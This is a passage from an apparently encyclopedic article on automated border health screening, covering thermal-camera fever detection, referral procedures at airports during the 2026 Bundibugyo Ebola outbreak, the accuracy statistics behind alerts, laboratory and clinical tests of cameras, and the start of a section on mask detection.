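# Automated health screening at borders and the officers who act on its alerts

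## How automated border health screening works

Automated border health screening uses cameras and software at airports, seaports and land crossings to pick out travellers who may be ill or who have not met a health rule. Countries screen people arriving (entry screening) and people leaving (exit screening). The device takes a reading, compares it with a limit and gives an alert if the reading exceeds it. A person then decides whether the traveller walks on, waits for a further check or goes to hospital. Most systems detect raised skin temperature, because many infections cause fever and a camera can measure skin temperature from a distance. Others check for a missing mask or an invalid health document.

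Thermal cameras spread through airports during the SARS outbreak of 2003 and have returned with each large outbreak since. *An Overview of Thermal Infrared Imaging-Based Screenings during Pandemic Emergencies* (Perpetuini, Filippini and colleagues, 2021) describes their use at Narita airport in Japan during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Australia also used them in that pandemic, but in 2013 a government health committee decided against deploying them in future ones, according to the National COVID-19 Health and Research Advisory Committee's *Thermal scanning* (2020). The World Health Organization (WHO) called for exit screening during the West African Ebola outbreak and set out the method in *Exit Screening at Airports, Ports and Land Crossings* (2014). The cameras returned with COVID-19 in 2020 and again in May 2026 with an outbreak of the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola in the Democratic Republic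 of the Congo (DRC). Uganda began screening on 16 May and extended it to 38 sites, according to WHO's *Screening at Uganda's points of entry and exit strengthens Ebola outbreak response* (2026). By October, passengers were queuing for temperature checks in Lagos (Africanews, *Nigeria steps up airport health screenings over Ebola fears*, 2026), and in November Ghana announced checks on every passenger arriving in Accra (The Rio Times, *Ghana Screens All Arrivals for Ebola*).

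### One traveller, from reading to referral

A team led by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) visited Entebbe International Airport in Uganda in June 2026. ECDC's *Fact-finding mission on airport exit screening* (2026) describes a screening station at the entrance for departing travellers, with hand sanitiser, a fixed thermal camera, and staff who reviewed the health declaration each traveller had filled in online. Such a camera measures skin temperature as a traveller approaches, and its software gives an alert if the reading reaches a set value, called the threshold. A traveller whose reading is below the threshold and whose declaration raises no concerns goes on to check-in. After an alert, staff take the traveller to a space near the first station, where medical personnel interview them. This is the secondary check, which official guidance calls secondary screening.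 If the medical personnel want the traveller isolated at once, an ambulance stationed at the airport can take the traveller to a nearby hospital. Sending someone on for assessment, testing or isolation is called a referral.

*State of readiness at Point of Entry* (Masilela, 2026) sets out the South African port health service's procedure for a traveller with a raised temperature. Workers at the screening point notify the port health officer, the official responsible for health measures there. The officer asks about symptoms, when they started and where the traveller has been, and has the traveller escorted to an interview area away from other people. If the site has a port health clinic, the traveller goes there. Otherwise, the officer carries out the secondary check with a risk assessment form. A traveller who meets the definition of a suspected case stays in isolation until an ambulance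 takes them to a designated hospital. Meanwhile, the officer collects details of possible contacts and informs the provincial health authorities.

Diagnosis has to wait until the traveller reaches a hospital, because WHO considered laboratory testing unfeasible during exit screening. Under WHO's 2014 guidance, departing travellers with symptoms consistent with Ebola may not board and go for medical evaluation. Those with a known exposure but no symptoms may not board until the 21-day incubation period has ended. According to *Information for Travelers Returning from Ebola-Affected Areas* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), most arriving travellers without symptoms continue to their destination and receive text messages reminding them to monitor their health for 21 days. Those who may have Ebola go to hospital for evaluation and isolation.

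The first screener does not have to be a clinician. WHO wants people with public health or medical training only for the secondary check. CDC's *Considerations for Health Screening for COVID-19 at Points of Entry*, written for health ministries, lets the first check be done by anyone who can competently take a temperature, spot signs of illness, review a form and decide whom to send on. That could include contractors, security staff and clerks. According to WHO, the seven people at Uganda's land crossing in Arua include a data clerk and an enumerator. In Accra, by contrast, port health officers do the first check.

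The border officer who decides whether to admit a traveller may have no part in the health check. In the United States in 2026, the Department of Homeland Security decided which travellers had to land at a designated airport. CDC staff there observed them for signs of illness, and a CDC public health officer evaluated anyone with symptoms.

Of these steps, a fixed camera automates the measurement, the comparison and the alert, and people do everything after that. Moving a form online changes little, as staff at Entebbe still read the digital declarations. ECDC thought the screening staff in Uganda and the DRC could use clearer instructions on which answers should lead to a secondary check. The rules vary. One "yes" on the questionnaire was enough in WHO's 2014 guidance, whereas Masilela gives two or more as the trigger in South Africa. Some travellers are sent to a secondary check without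 an alert. From 23 May 2026, the Uganda Civil Aviation Authority's *S04/26 Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Disease (BUEVD) Health Measures for Entebbe International Airport* (2026) required one for anyone who had passed through the DRC in the previous 21 days.

### Fixed cameras and hand-held thermometers

Fixed cameras and hand-held infrared thermometers both measure skin temperature without contact, but they require different amounts of work from the officer. A fixed camera uses infrared thermography, which measures a surface's temperature from the infrared radiation it gives off, to produce a coloured image of the skin. The software has to find a face in that image, often with the help of an ordinary camera beside it, and then choose which part of the face to measure. The inner corners of the eyes are a good choice because their temperature closely follows the body's core temperature. Perpetuini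 and colleagues cite work recommending that the camera measure them from 80 to 120 cm away and as near to face-on as possible, which is difficult when people are walking through a door with luggage. The National COVID-19 Health and Research Advisory Committee noted in 2020 that thermal imaging systems had not been shown to work when measuring several people at once.

An officer using a hand-held thermometer has to aim it and, according to CDC, hold it at a certain distance from the temporal artery in the forehead, because holding it too near or too far affects the reading. Most models also need 15 to 60 seconds between readings. CDC's COVID-19 guide recommends two screeners for every 60 travellers an hour, one to watch the travellers and take temperatures and the other to ask questions or review forms. Screening 300 passengers in an hour would therefore take ten screeners, which explains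 much of the appeal of cameras. The officer usually also reads the temperature and compares it with the threshold, a step that a camera's software performs the same way every time.

Some airports use both. At N'djili airport in Kinshasa, ECDC's team found fixed cameras and staff taking individual temperatures at the same first station.

### What each check stands in for

Each of these checks measures something easier to observe than the infection itself. That measurement doesn't always match whether a person is infected, and better equipment cannot remove this source of error.

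A temperature check measures skin temperature, which is an imperfect sign of fever, and fever is an imperfect sign of the disease screeners are looking for. Skin is cooler than the inside of the body, and its temperature also depends on sun, cold air and exertion. In one study that Perpetuini and colleagues review, the forehead was about 2 °C cooler than the ear, and the researchers proposed 36 °C at the forehead as the threshold for fever. Fever can also come from other illnesses, such as influenza and malaria, and some people with the disease being screened for have no fever. In the reviews gathered by the National COVID-19 Health and Research Advisory Committee, 78 to 83% of COVID-19 patients of all ages had a fever, but only 51 to 59% of those aged 18 or younger did. Those figures count a fever at any time during the illness, so the share who have one when they walk past a camera must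 be lower.

The first Ebola patients identified in Kenya and Nigeria in October 2026 had both passed through Entebbe airport. Xinhua's *Uganda tightens Ebola screening after 2 patients transit* (2026) reports Uganda's health ministry as saying that the first had taken paracetamol to suppress a fever and got through thermal screening, and that the second had no symptoms while in transit. If that is right, the cameras may have measured both people's temperatures correctly. The ministry's response included more temperature scanners at the airport, but its permanent secretary, Diana Atwine, warned that scanners alone could not guarantee detection.

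In a mask check, software classifies the face in an image as covered or bare. The result shows whether the traveller is following a rule meant to reduce the spread of a respiratory infection. Under the interim COVID-19 guidance *Technical considerations for implementing a risk-based approach to international travel*, all international travellers were expected to follow measures such as mask use at points of entry. A missing-mask alert gives the officer no information about the traveller's health, and the obvious remedy is to ask the traveller to put on a mask.

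Health documents are indirect evidence about the past. A vaccination certificate is evidence of immunity, a negative test result is evidence that the traveller was not infected on the day of the sample, and a declaration is evidence of the traveller's symptoms and contacts. Software can establish that a form is complete or a certificate genuine, but the holder can still be infectious. The declaration is probably the weakest evidence, since it relies on people reporting facts that may stop them from travelling. ECDC recommended adding short interviews to the declarations at Entebbe and N'djili partly for this reason. Other documents are not evidence of health. The passenger locator form that Uganda required before boarding in November 2026, described in The Rio Times' *Uganda Tightens Ebola Rules for Travellers* (2026), helps officials trace contacts if a case is found later.

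### How often an alert is correct

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it passes. Both describe the test. Prevalence describes the crowd: it is the share of the people screened who have the condition. An officer looking at an alert wants to know something that depends on all three, the positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that are correct:

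Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the proportion of people screened who trigger a correct alert, and the denominator is the proportion who trigger any alert, correct or false.

Suppose 10,000 travellers pass a camera and 10 of them have a fever, a prevalence of 0.1%. The camera has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. *Clinical Use of Infrared Thermography* (Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski, 2026) puts the sensitivities reported for fever at roughly 60 to 90%, so the figure used here is at the top of that range. The camera flags 9 of the 10 people with a fever and misses one. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 people without a fever, or about 500. So 9 of about 509 alerts are correct, or 1.8%.

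Low prevalence is the main reason so few alerts are correct. If 100 of the 10,000 had a fever, the same camera would give 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so 15% would be correct. Perpetuini and colleagues cite a thermal system used in a healthcare setting that had 70% sensitivity and 92% specificity. Both figures were worse than the imaginary camera's, yet 42% of the system's alerts were correct. Together, these figures imply that about 8% of the people it scanned had a fever. An airport, where fewer people have a fever, will therefore see a lower share of correct alerts than a supplier quotes from a hospital trial. CDC suggests that screening may be most useful early in an outbreak, when it can slow the spread to new areas, but that is also when few travellers have the disease and the share of correct alerts is lowest.

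### Moving the threshold

Feverish and healthy people overlap in skin temperature, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering it catches more fevers and stops more healthy people; raising it does the reverse. Say that a lower setting lifts the camera's sensitivity from 90 to 95% and cuts its specificity from 95 to 85%. Among the same 10,000 travellers it now catches 9.5 fevers on average instead of 9, and the false alerts go from about 500 to about 1,500. A higher setting with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity would reduce the false alerts to about 100, at the price of missing 3 fevers in 10. (These pairs are invented; how steep the trade is depends on the device and the conditions.)

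The better setting depends on how serious a missed case is compared with a false alert, and on how many people are available to handle the alerts. In its COVID-19 guide, CDC says that one secondary screener per shift is usually enough at each point of entry. If each secondary check takes five minutes, 509 alerts would take about 42 hours. A checkpoint with that staffing would have to raise the threshold, rush the checks or leave some alerts unchecked.

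WHO's 2014 guidance for Ebola sent travellers who measured 38 °C or above at the first check to a secondary check, which used a threshold of 38.6 °C. WHO set the first threshold lower because the measuring devices vary in sensitivity, accepting more false alerts at a stage where a mistake delays the traveller by a few minutes. Someone who measured 38.3 °C at both checks would trigger an alert at the first, but could fly after the second if they had no symptoms and no known exposure.

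### What a secondary check adds

Suppose that everyone flagged in the example has a secondary check with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and that its errors are independent of the camera's. The check confirms about 8.6 of the 9 people correctly flagged and refers 5 of the 500 wrongly flagged. The share of flagged travellers who have a fever rises from under 2% after the camera to 63% after the secondary check. Overall sensitivity falls slightly, because the secondary check misses 5% of the fevers the camera detected and isn't given to the traveller the camera missed.

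That calculation assumes that the two checks are independent. A traveller who has run to the gate or stood in the sun has a warm forehead, and a hand-held thermometer pointed at it a minute later will probably give a high reading too. A check with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 100 people if it tested all 9,990 travellers without a fever. In the worst case, those 100 are all among the 500 whom the camera wrongly flagged, so 100 false referrals remain instead of 5. Only about 8% of the referrals are then correct, although neither device's specificity has changed.

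| Among 10,000 travellers, 10 with a fever | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Fevers missed | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 9 | 500 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Camera, then an independent check | 8.6 | 5 | 1.4 | 63% |
| Camera, then a check that errs on the same people | 9 | 100 | 1 | 8% |

The secondary check should use a different kind of measurement from the first. Perpetuini and colleagues describe one protocol that sets the contactless threshold at 37.5 °C and rechecks borderline readings with a contact thermometer. The ear and mouth are not exposed to sun and wind as the forehead is, so a thermometer placed there is less likely to misread the same travellers as the contactless one.

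Even a perfect thermometer can only detect a fever, not its cause. If one of the 10 feverish travellers has Ebola and the other nine have something else, the 13 or 14 referrals left after the independent check include, on average, slightly less than one Ebola case. ECDC's *Estimation of the importation risk of Bundibugyo virus into the EU/EEA* (2026) warned in June that entry screening based on symptoms alone would probably have low specificity and lead to the unnecessary isolation and testing of a potentially large number of people for each true case.

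Two checks can miss the same infected travellers, just as they can raise false alerts for the same healthy ones. Paracetamol that brings down a fever lowers both ear and forehead readings, so a second thermometer doesn't help. An interview or a declaration might help, since it covers exposure and doesn't depend on temperature. But CDC lists taking medication to hide symptoms and not disclosing exposure as two ways travellers respond to the wish to avoid a disrupted journey, and a traveller who does the first has the same reason to do the second.

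## Laboratory and clinical tests of temperature screening

The worked examples above assumed values for a camera's sensitivity and specificity. Researchers measure the real values by pointing cameras at a heated plate of known temperature, or at people whose temperature they also take with an oral thermometer. In the best of these tests, both exceed 90%, though under conditions that few airports could reproduce.

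### From infrared radiation to a temperature

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and more of it as it warms. For an ideal emitter, called a blackbody, the total rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature. *Best practices for standardized performance testing of infrared thermographs* (Ghassemi, Pfefer and colleagues, 2018) reports that emission from human tissue peaks at a wavelength of about 9.3 micrometres, so cameras for this work often detect wavelengths of roughly 7 to 14 micrometres. The usual detector is an uncooled microbolometer, a grid of tiny heat-sensitive elements. Radiation warms each element and changes its electrical resistance, and software converts that change into a temperature for one pixel.

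To do so, the software needs the skin's emissivity (ε), the fraction of a blackbody's radiation that a real surface gives off at the same temperature. For skin this is about 0.98. The skin also reflects a little radiation from the room. At close range, where the air absorbs almost nothing, the camera receives:

Radiation = σ × [ε × (skin temperature)⁴ + (1 − ε) × (temperature of surroundings)⁴]

Here σ is a physical constant, and the temperatures are in kelvins. The software solves the equation for skin temperature. If it treated skin as a perfect emitter, a face at 35 °C in a room at 22 °C would read about 0.24 °C too low.

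Drift in the detector can cause a larger error. A face that warms by 1 °C emits only 1.3% more radiation, so a slight change in the detector's response looks like a change in the face's temperature. The maker of one camera that Ghassemi and colleagues tested said it could detect differences of less than 0.05 °C but was accurate only to within ±2 °C. Such a camera is much better at comparing the temperatures of two faces than at measuring either one. Keeping a blackbody source of known temperature in the picture lets the software correct for drift. If the source is at 35.0 °C and the camera reads 34.6 °C, the software adds 0.4 °C to every pixel.

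Skin temperature differs from core body temperature, even when it is measured correctly. Foster, Lloyd and Havenith (2021) note in *Non-contact infrared assessment of human body temperature* that measuring core temperature directly is often invasive and usually requires close contact. Some systems therefore report skin temperature and use a lower threshold, while others convert the reading into an estimate of core temperature. The conversion has to account for air temperature, because skin temperature lies between air temperature and core temperature. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Infrared Fever Detectors Used for COVID-19 Aren't As Accurate As You Think*, a 4 °C change in room temperature shifts the core estimate by 1 °C if the device ignores it. That article is a guest post by the maker of a competing system, so its criticisms of other products warrant some caution.

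### What the international standard requires

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for temperature screening systems, IEC 80601-2-59, treats the camera and its reference source as one instrument, called a screening thermograph. The face must fill at least 240 by 180 pixels of the image. Under a companion report, ISO/TR 13154, operators should screen one person at a time in a room at 20 to 24 °C with 10 to 50% humidity, and measure temperature at the inner corners of the eyes.

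Ghassemi and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tried out the standard's tests on two moderately priced cameras. They placed a second blackbody 0.8 metres away as the target and, for the stability test, recorded its temperature every 15 seconds for eight hours.

| Test | Limit (°C) | Camera 1 with reference source (°C) | Camera 2 with reference source (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
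| Stability over 8 hours (three standard deviations) | below 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Drift (measured over two weeks) | below 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Largest difference between 29 points in the image | below 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Smallest difference an observer can make out | 0.1 or less | 0.03–0.06 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Error plus uncertainty, 34 to 39 °C | 0.5 or less | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Without the reference source, neither camera met the limits for stability or drift. Three standard deviations came to 0.3 °C for the first camera and 0.8 °C for the second. Over a single shift, variation of this size could turn a normal reading into an alert or an alert into a normal reading.

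Both cameras failed the standard's test for evenness across the image, but the test is unreliable. It compares the centre, the corners and 24 random points. When the team chose new random points 100 times on one image from the first camera, the result ranged from 0.21 to 0.47 °C. They proposed using the standard deviation of all the pixels instead. They also knew of no commercial blackbody that had the emissivity the standard recommends and worked at skin temperatures. A supplier's claim to comply with the standard is therefore less reliable than it sounds, unless the supplier also says how it ran the tests.

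The standard does not include a trial on people, so a camera can meet every limit in the table without having been tested on anyone with a fever.

### Which part of the face to measure

The same FDA group tested its two cameras at a university health centre in Maryland (Zhou, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2020, *Clinical evaluation of fever-screening thermography*). The team recruited 596 adults between November 2016 and May 2018. Each person waited 15 minutes indoors, sat down, took off any glasses, moved hair off the forehead and faced the cameras from 0.6 to 0.8 metres away. The team compared 17 measurements of the face with the average of two careful oral readings. After discarding inconsistent oral readings and images blurred by movement, they had 544 people for one camera and 540 for the other. Of these, 47 had an oral temperature of at least 37.5 °C.

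They scored each measurement by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a fever gives a higher reading than a randomly chosen person without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The warmest point on the forehead scored 0.86 and 0.87 on the two cameras. Small patches at the inner corners of the eyes, the method closest to the ISO recommendation, scored 0.88 and 0.92. The warmest point anywhere on the face did best, at 0.95 and 0.97, and a wider band around the eyes was about as good.

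The forehead did worse partly because moving air cools it more easily. Taking the warmest point also allows for differences between faces. The warmest point was at the inner corner of the eye in 60% of images, around the mouth in 22% and at the nose in 4%. A mask would therefore cover it on about a quarter of faces, which is a problem because many COVID-19 checkpoints would have had to use this method on masked travellers.

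At the best threshold for the warmest point, one camera caught 85% of the fevers with 94% specificity, and the other caught 94% with 89% specificity. Both cameras caught every fever of 38 °C or more, but only 19 people had one, and detecting all 19 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 82%. The team also chose the thresholds and measured the performance on the same people, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it is.

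Two cameras measured nearly the same people at the same time, with a reference source in view, but the best threshold for detecting a 38 °C fever was 36.29 °C on one and 36.87 °C on the other. An airport that copies a threshold from another make of camera could therefore set its own more than half a degree too high or too low.

### Three cameras compared with asking

Asking people whether they have a fever is cheaper than screening them with thermal cameras. In *Comparison of 3 Infrared Thermal Detection Systems and Self-Report*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2010) tested both methods on 2,873 adults in emergency departments in Chicago, Atlanta and Albuquerque. Researchers first asked patients, "Do you feel like you have a fever now?" Patients then stood in front of three cameras, and staff took their oral temperatures. Only 64 patients (2.2%) had an oral temperature of 37.8 °C or more.

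| Method | Best threshold (skin) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptoTherm (about $22,000) | 35.2 °C | 91% | 86% | 17.9% |
| FLIR (about $16,000) | 35.8 °C | 90% | 80% | 18.4% |
| Wahl (about $8,000) | 31.8 °C | 80% | 65% | 5.7% |
| Self-report | none | 75% | 84.7% | 10.1% |

The two more expensive cameras detected fever better than asking patients whether they had one, but the cheapest camera did worse. A quarter of the patients with a fever said they had none, although they were in a hospital and had no reason to hide it. Counting either a high reading or a "yes" answer as an alert raised the OptoTherm's sensitivity only to 94% and cut its specificity to 78%.

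However, the cameras' published specificities don't fit the other published figures. The FLIR flagged 247 of 2,515 patients, but with a specificity of 80% it would have given about 490 false alerts, twice the number of alerts it actually gave. The number of alerts and the share that were correct imply a specificity of about 92% for the FLIR, 91% for the OptoTherm and 73% for the Wahl. With these specificities, the FLIR is slightly more specific than the OptoTherm and no longer falls behind self-report, while the Wahl is still last. Anyone using the published specificities to plan staffing would expect too many false alerts.

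Nguyen and colleagues also found that with the OptoTherm's threshold set to 37.8 °C, the usual definition of a fever, its specificity was close to 100% but its sensitivity fell to 6.4%. The camera missed most fevers because it was measuring skin, which is usually cooler than the body's core. Lowering the threshold to 34.7 °C caught almost every fever but also flagged 36% of the people without one.

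### How large the errors are

Room temperature varied in the emergency departments, so Nguyen and colleagues could estimate its effect. Among patients with the same oral temperature, skin readings were 0.13 to 0.16 degrees higher for each degree the room was warmer. Men had higher skin readings than women with the same oral temperature, possibly because of facial hair, cosmetics or differences in fat under the skin.

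Much less evidence exists on how movement affects readings. ECAM's *How effective are thermal cameras at detecting fevers*, a security vendor's web page, cites a test in which one man's temperature reading was 36.4 °C while he walked and 36.8 °C after he stood still for a few seconds.

| Source of error | Approximate effect on the reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Room 4 °C warmer | 0.5–0.6 °C higher | Nguyen and colleagues, 3 cameras |
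| No reference source | varies by 0.3–0.8 °C either way within 8 hours | Ghassemi and colleagues, 2 cameras |
| Position in the image | differs by 0.3–0.4 °C | Ghassemi and colleagues, 2 cameras |
| Forehead instead of the warmest point | 0.3–1.6 °C lower | Zhou and colleagues, 2 cameras |
| Man instead of woman | 0.1–0.3 °C higher | Nguyen and colleagues, 3 cameras |
| Walking instead of standing | 0.3 °C lower | ECAM, one person |
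| Cold or covered skin near the measured spot | can exceed 1 °C | IEEE Spectrum, a competitor's claim |

A mild fever of 37.5 °C is only half a degree below the 38 °C threshold that many programmes use, so several of these errors are as large as the difference that matters to the officer. Some errors may cancel out, but a cold, draughty hall would shift most travellers' readings in the same direction.

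Distance matters partly because it reduces detail. At 0.8 metres, each pixel in the FDA group's set-up covered about a millimetre of face. At 4 metres, each pixel would cover about 5 millimetres with the same lens, leaving two or three pixels across the patch at the corner of the eye that Zhou and colleagues measured. *Mobile Robotic Platform for Contactless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports that both distance and room temperature affected a hospital robot's camera. The system estimates the distance from the size of the face in the image and corrects the reading.

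The errors caused by glasses and exertion are harder to measure because good studies remove them. Both clinical teams had people take off their glasses, and the 15-minute wait in Maryland gave anyone who had hurried there time to cool down. These errors return at a checkpoint, and neither study estimated their size.

Fever-reducing drugs may also hide fevers from screening. In the emergency departments, patients who had taken a painkiller or fever reducer in the previous eight hours had slightly higher temperatures than the rest, presumably because people with fevers are more likely to take them. Of the 64 patients with a confirmed fever, 39 had taken one. The drugs evidently don't always bring a temperature back to normal, but the study could not show how many other patients would have had a fever without them.

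### Comparing studies at the same prevalence

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how many of the people screened have a fever, so published figures for different cameras are hard to compare. A 2009 review adjusted for this by recalculating the results of six fever-screening studies, mainly in hospitals, as if 1% of the people in each had a fever. In the original studies, 1.2% to 16.9% of people had a fever, and 0.9% to 76.0% of alerts were correct. After the adjustment, the share of correct alerts still ranged from 3.5% to 65.4%.

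*Review of the efficacy of infrared thermography for screening infectious diseases* (Khaksari, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) lists two studies that imply very different proportions of correct alerts. One, of 500 children in Hong Kong, found 89.4% sensitivity and 75.4% specificity. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them with a fever, a system with that accuracy would produce 89 correct alerts and about 2,435 false ones, so 3.5% of its alerts would be correct. The other study, from a hospital in Taiwan, found 75% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity. In the same population, that would produce 75 correct alerts and about 40 false ones, so 65.4% would be correct. The Taiwanese system would miss more than twice as many fevers, but an officer would have far more reason to believe its alerts.

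When fevers are rare, a small gain in specificity can raise the share of correct alerts more than a large gain in sensitivity. If 0.1% of travellers had a fever, only 16% of alerts would be correct with the Taiwanese figures, and less than 0.4% with the Hong Kong figures. But a camera with high specificity can still miss most fevers. Khaksari and colleagues list a 2020 study in Pakistan in which the system had 98% specificity but only 13.6% sensitivity, so it missed about six out of seven fevers.

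### Cameras that move readings towards normal

In the United States, manufacturers normally need FDA clearance before selling thermal cameras that measure people's temperature. In April 2020, the FDA said it would not object to the sale of uncleared systems during the COVID-19 emergency if they created no undue risk. It recommended the IEC standard and the ISO report but did not require manufacturers to follow them. Healy, Segal and colleagues (2021) report in *Globally deployed COVID-19 fever screening devices using infrared thermographs* that more than 214 companies came to sell such systems, most of them new to the field. Healy and most of his co-authors work for IPVM, a subscription publication that tests surveillance equipment.

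Researchers tested seven of the new temperature-screening products. The devices gave a reading only when they detected a face, so the team printed a face on paper, cut a window in the forehead and put a blackbody behind it. They raised the blackbody's temperature from 35 to 40 °C in quarter-degree steps and checked each step with two FDA-cleared devices, a FLIR camera and a hand-held thermometer.

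| Device | Lowest and highest reading (°C) | Rise in reading per 1 °C of real warming |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR E54 (cleared, for comparison) | 35.0–40.0 | 1.00 |
| Hikvision | 35.6–39.6 | 0.80 |
| Dahua | 35.4–39.4 | 0.77 |
| Meridian | 36.9–39.8 | 0.60 |
| ZKTeco | 36.3–39.0 | 0.58 |
| Certify | 36.4–39.0 | 0.53 |
| TVT | 36.6–37.8 | 0.22 |
| Bems | 36.5–36.8 | 0.00 |

All seven terminals overstated low temperatures and understated high ones. The Bems terminal showed a healthy temperature whatever the target's actual temperature. On the Certify terminal, the target had to reach about 38.8 °C before the screen showed 38 °C. Zhou and colleagues found that the warmest point on the face was 1.2 to 1.3 °C cooler than the mouth. A facial temperature of 38.8 °C would therefore correspond to an oral temperature of around 40 °C. Secondary checks can't correct this error because travellers whose readings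 look normal don't receive them.

Healy and colleagues conclude that the software adjusts readings deliberately. It is hard to think of another explanation for the TVT and Bems terminals, but the case against the Hikvision and Dahua cameras is weaker. Following the makers' instructions, the testers had calibrated both cameras by subtracting 1.6 °C, so that a 37 °C target read 37 °C. If this lowered every reading equally, then without the subtraction the cameras would have read above the surface temperature at every step, as a device that estimates core temperature should. In body-temperature mode, the cleared hand-held thermometer's reading rose by 0.78 °C for each degree of target temperature, about the same as these two cameras. One of the cameras in the FDA group's own laboratory read 0.23 °C too high at 34 °C and 0.33 °C too low at 39 °C, so mild compression can occur even where nobody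 suspects tampering.

A device may compress its readings for a legitimate statistical reason. If skin temperature is a poor guide to oral temperature, the best estimate of a person's oral temperature is closer to the average than the skin reading suggests. Using that estimate reduces the typical error but hides the unusually high temperatures that screening is meant to find. An operator who knew about the compression could lower the threshold to compensate, except on a device like the Bems, whose readings contain almost no information. But the makers of these seven products had not disclosed any compression in their manuals or specifications.

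The test used only one unit of each model and no human subjects, and the humidity was above the FDA's recommended maximum of 50%, though the two cleared devices stayed accurate in the same room. In a later study, researchers at Deakin University in Australia compared three systems with oral thermometers on 71 people. IPVM's *Nature Scientific Study Of Fever Cameras Confirms Accuracy Problems And 'Correction Algorithm'* reports that all three had accuracy problems and one used a correction algorithm. IPVM was describing support for its own earlier test, but the Deakin researchers had no part in that test.

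*Noncontact Sensing of Contagion* notes that the FDA meant its 2020 policy to last only as long as the public health emergency, which the United States ended in May 2023. The end of the policy did not trigger a recall of the cameras that airports and other buyers had already installed. A border agency that takes one of these cameras out of storage for a new outbreak can repeat the essential part of the IPVM test in an hour with a blackbody and a printed face.

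### Skin colour

There is no obvious physical reason for skin pigment to affect a thermal camera. Pigment changes how skin absorbs visible light, but these cameras work at wavelengths more than ten times longer. Zhou and colleagues used an emissivity of 0.98 for everyone. However, a camera system also has to find the face and convert the reading, and either step could introduce an error. Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski list skin phenotype among the characteristics to consider when interpreting a thermal image, but they do not say how large its effect is.

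Neither of the large clinical tests can show whether sensitivity differs by race or skin colour. Zhou and colleagues recorded ethnicity but published no separate results by group. Of the 544 participants they tested with one camera, 78 were Black. If fevers were equally common in every group, about seven of those 78 had one, too few to reveal anything but a very large difference in sensitivity. Nguyen and colleagues had more patients but left race and skin colour out of their analysis.

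### Adding heart rate and breathing, and finding faces

Some research groups have tried to make alerts more specific by measuring other signs of infection. Khaksari and colleagues describe systems that combine a thermal camera with a microwave radar and a blood-flow meter, and others that use a fingertip sensor or an ordinary video camera. The radar detects breathing from chest movement, and the blood-flow meter or fingertip sensor measures the pulse. A person with an infection often has a fast pulse and fast breathing as well as a fever, so software that combines all three measurements should be less likely to flag someone whose forehead has been warmed by the sun.

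Khaksari and colleagues think these combinations could detect infections more reliably than temperature alone. At an airport, however, a traveller who has just run for a connection also has a fast pulse, fast breathing and warm skin, so the extra signs would reinforce a false alert. Fingertip sensors also require the physical contact that thermal cameras were supposed to avoid.

Walk-through systems find each face automatically to save time. *Graph–Tabular Latent Fusion for Non-Contact Body Temperature Prediction from Thermal Facial Landmarks* (2026) describes the two usual designs. Either an ordinary camera finds the face and the software transfers its position to the thermal image, or a trained program finds the face directly in the thermal image. Zhou and colleagues used the first design to locate the corners of the eyes in people sitting still in front of the camera, and had to mark the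 points by hand in about half of the images. Using the warmest point on the whole face avoids most of that work, but a condition such as sinusitis can then produce a hot spot unrelated to fever.

Many of the terminals that companies introduced in 2020 have too few pixels for either approach. Healy and colleagues report that the most common sensor resolution is 32 by 32, or 1,024 pixels for the entire view. The IEC standard requires 43,200 pixels on the face alone.

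Temperature screening still needs controlled conditions, even with newer software. In June 2026, Wnuk-Scardaccione and Bilski listed the lack of common protocols among the main barriers to medical thermography. They also noted that the high accuracy of machine learning on thermal images of diabetic feet came mostly from single hospitals that had tested the software on their own data. A program that predicts body temperature from a face also needs to be tested on data from outside the place where it was developed, preferably at a border.

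### From the clinic to the arrivals hall

Zhou and colleagues described their results as a likely best case. An arrivals hall lacks most of the controls they used, including the 15-minute wait. In the simpler procedure used in the emergency departments, each person still had to stand facing the cameras for two or three seconds. At that rate, 300 passengers from one flight would spend a total of 10 to 15 minutes in front of a single camera, not counting the time needed to handle alerts.

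The people tested also differ from airline passengers. About 94% of the Maryland participants were between 18 and 30. Emergency patients seek help because they feel ill, whereas people with a high fever may well cancel a flight. Fevers among passengers are therefore likely to be milder, and cameras miss mild fevers most often.

Hospital studies can count missed fevers because staff take everyone's temperature with a thermometer. Nguyen and colleagues judged this impractical at an airport because it would delay travellers and raise the ethical question of how to follow up those found to be ill. They noted that earlier airport studies had confirmed the temperatures only of people already identified as feverish, so the sensitivity and specificity of the screening are unknown. Researchers did obtain a comparable figure for airport travellers in New Zealand, where the warmest point on the face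 had an AUC of 0.71 for fevers of 37.5 °C, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 in Maryland.

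## Mask detection and health-document checks: tests and failures

Anyone who doubts a mask detector's alert can look at the traveller's face, whereas an officer can't check a thermal camera's temperature estimate by eye. Document checks are harder to verify than mask alerts, because an officer can read a vaccination record but can't tell by looking whether the vaccination took place or whether the software has applied the right entry rule.

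### From a video frame to a mask alert

A mask detector searches a frame from an ordinary video camera for faces. It crops each face, turns it upright and passes it to a second program, the classifier, which scores the face for each category, for example 0.90 for masked, 0.07 for wrongly masked and 0.03 for unmasked. The operator sets a confidence threshold for the alert. If the threshold is 0.80, a face that scores 0.85 for unmasked triggers an alert and one that scores 0.70 does not. Lowering the threshold catches more bare faces but produces more false alerts, as it does in fever screening.

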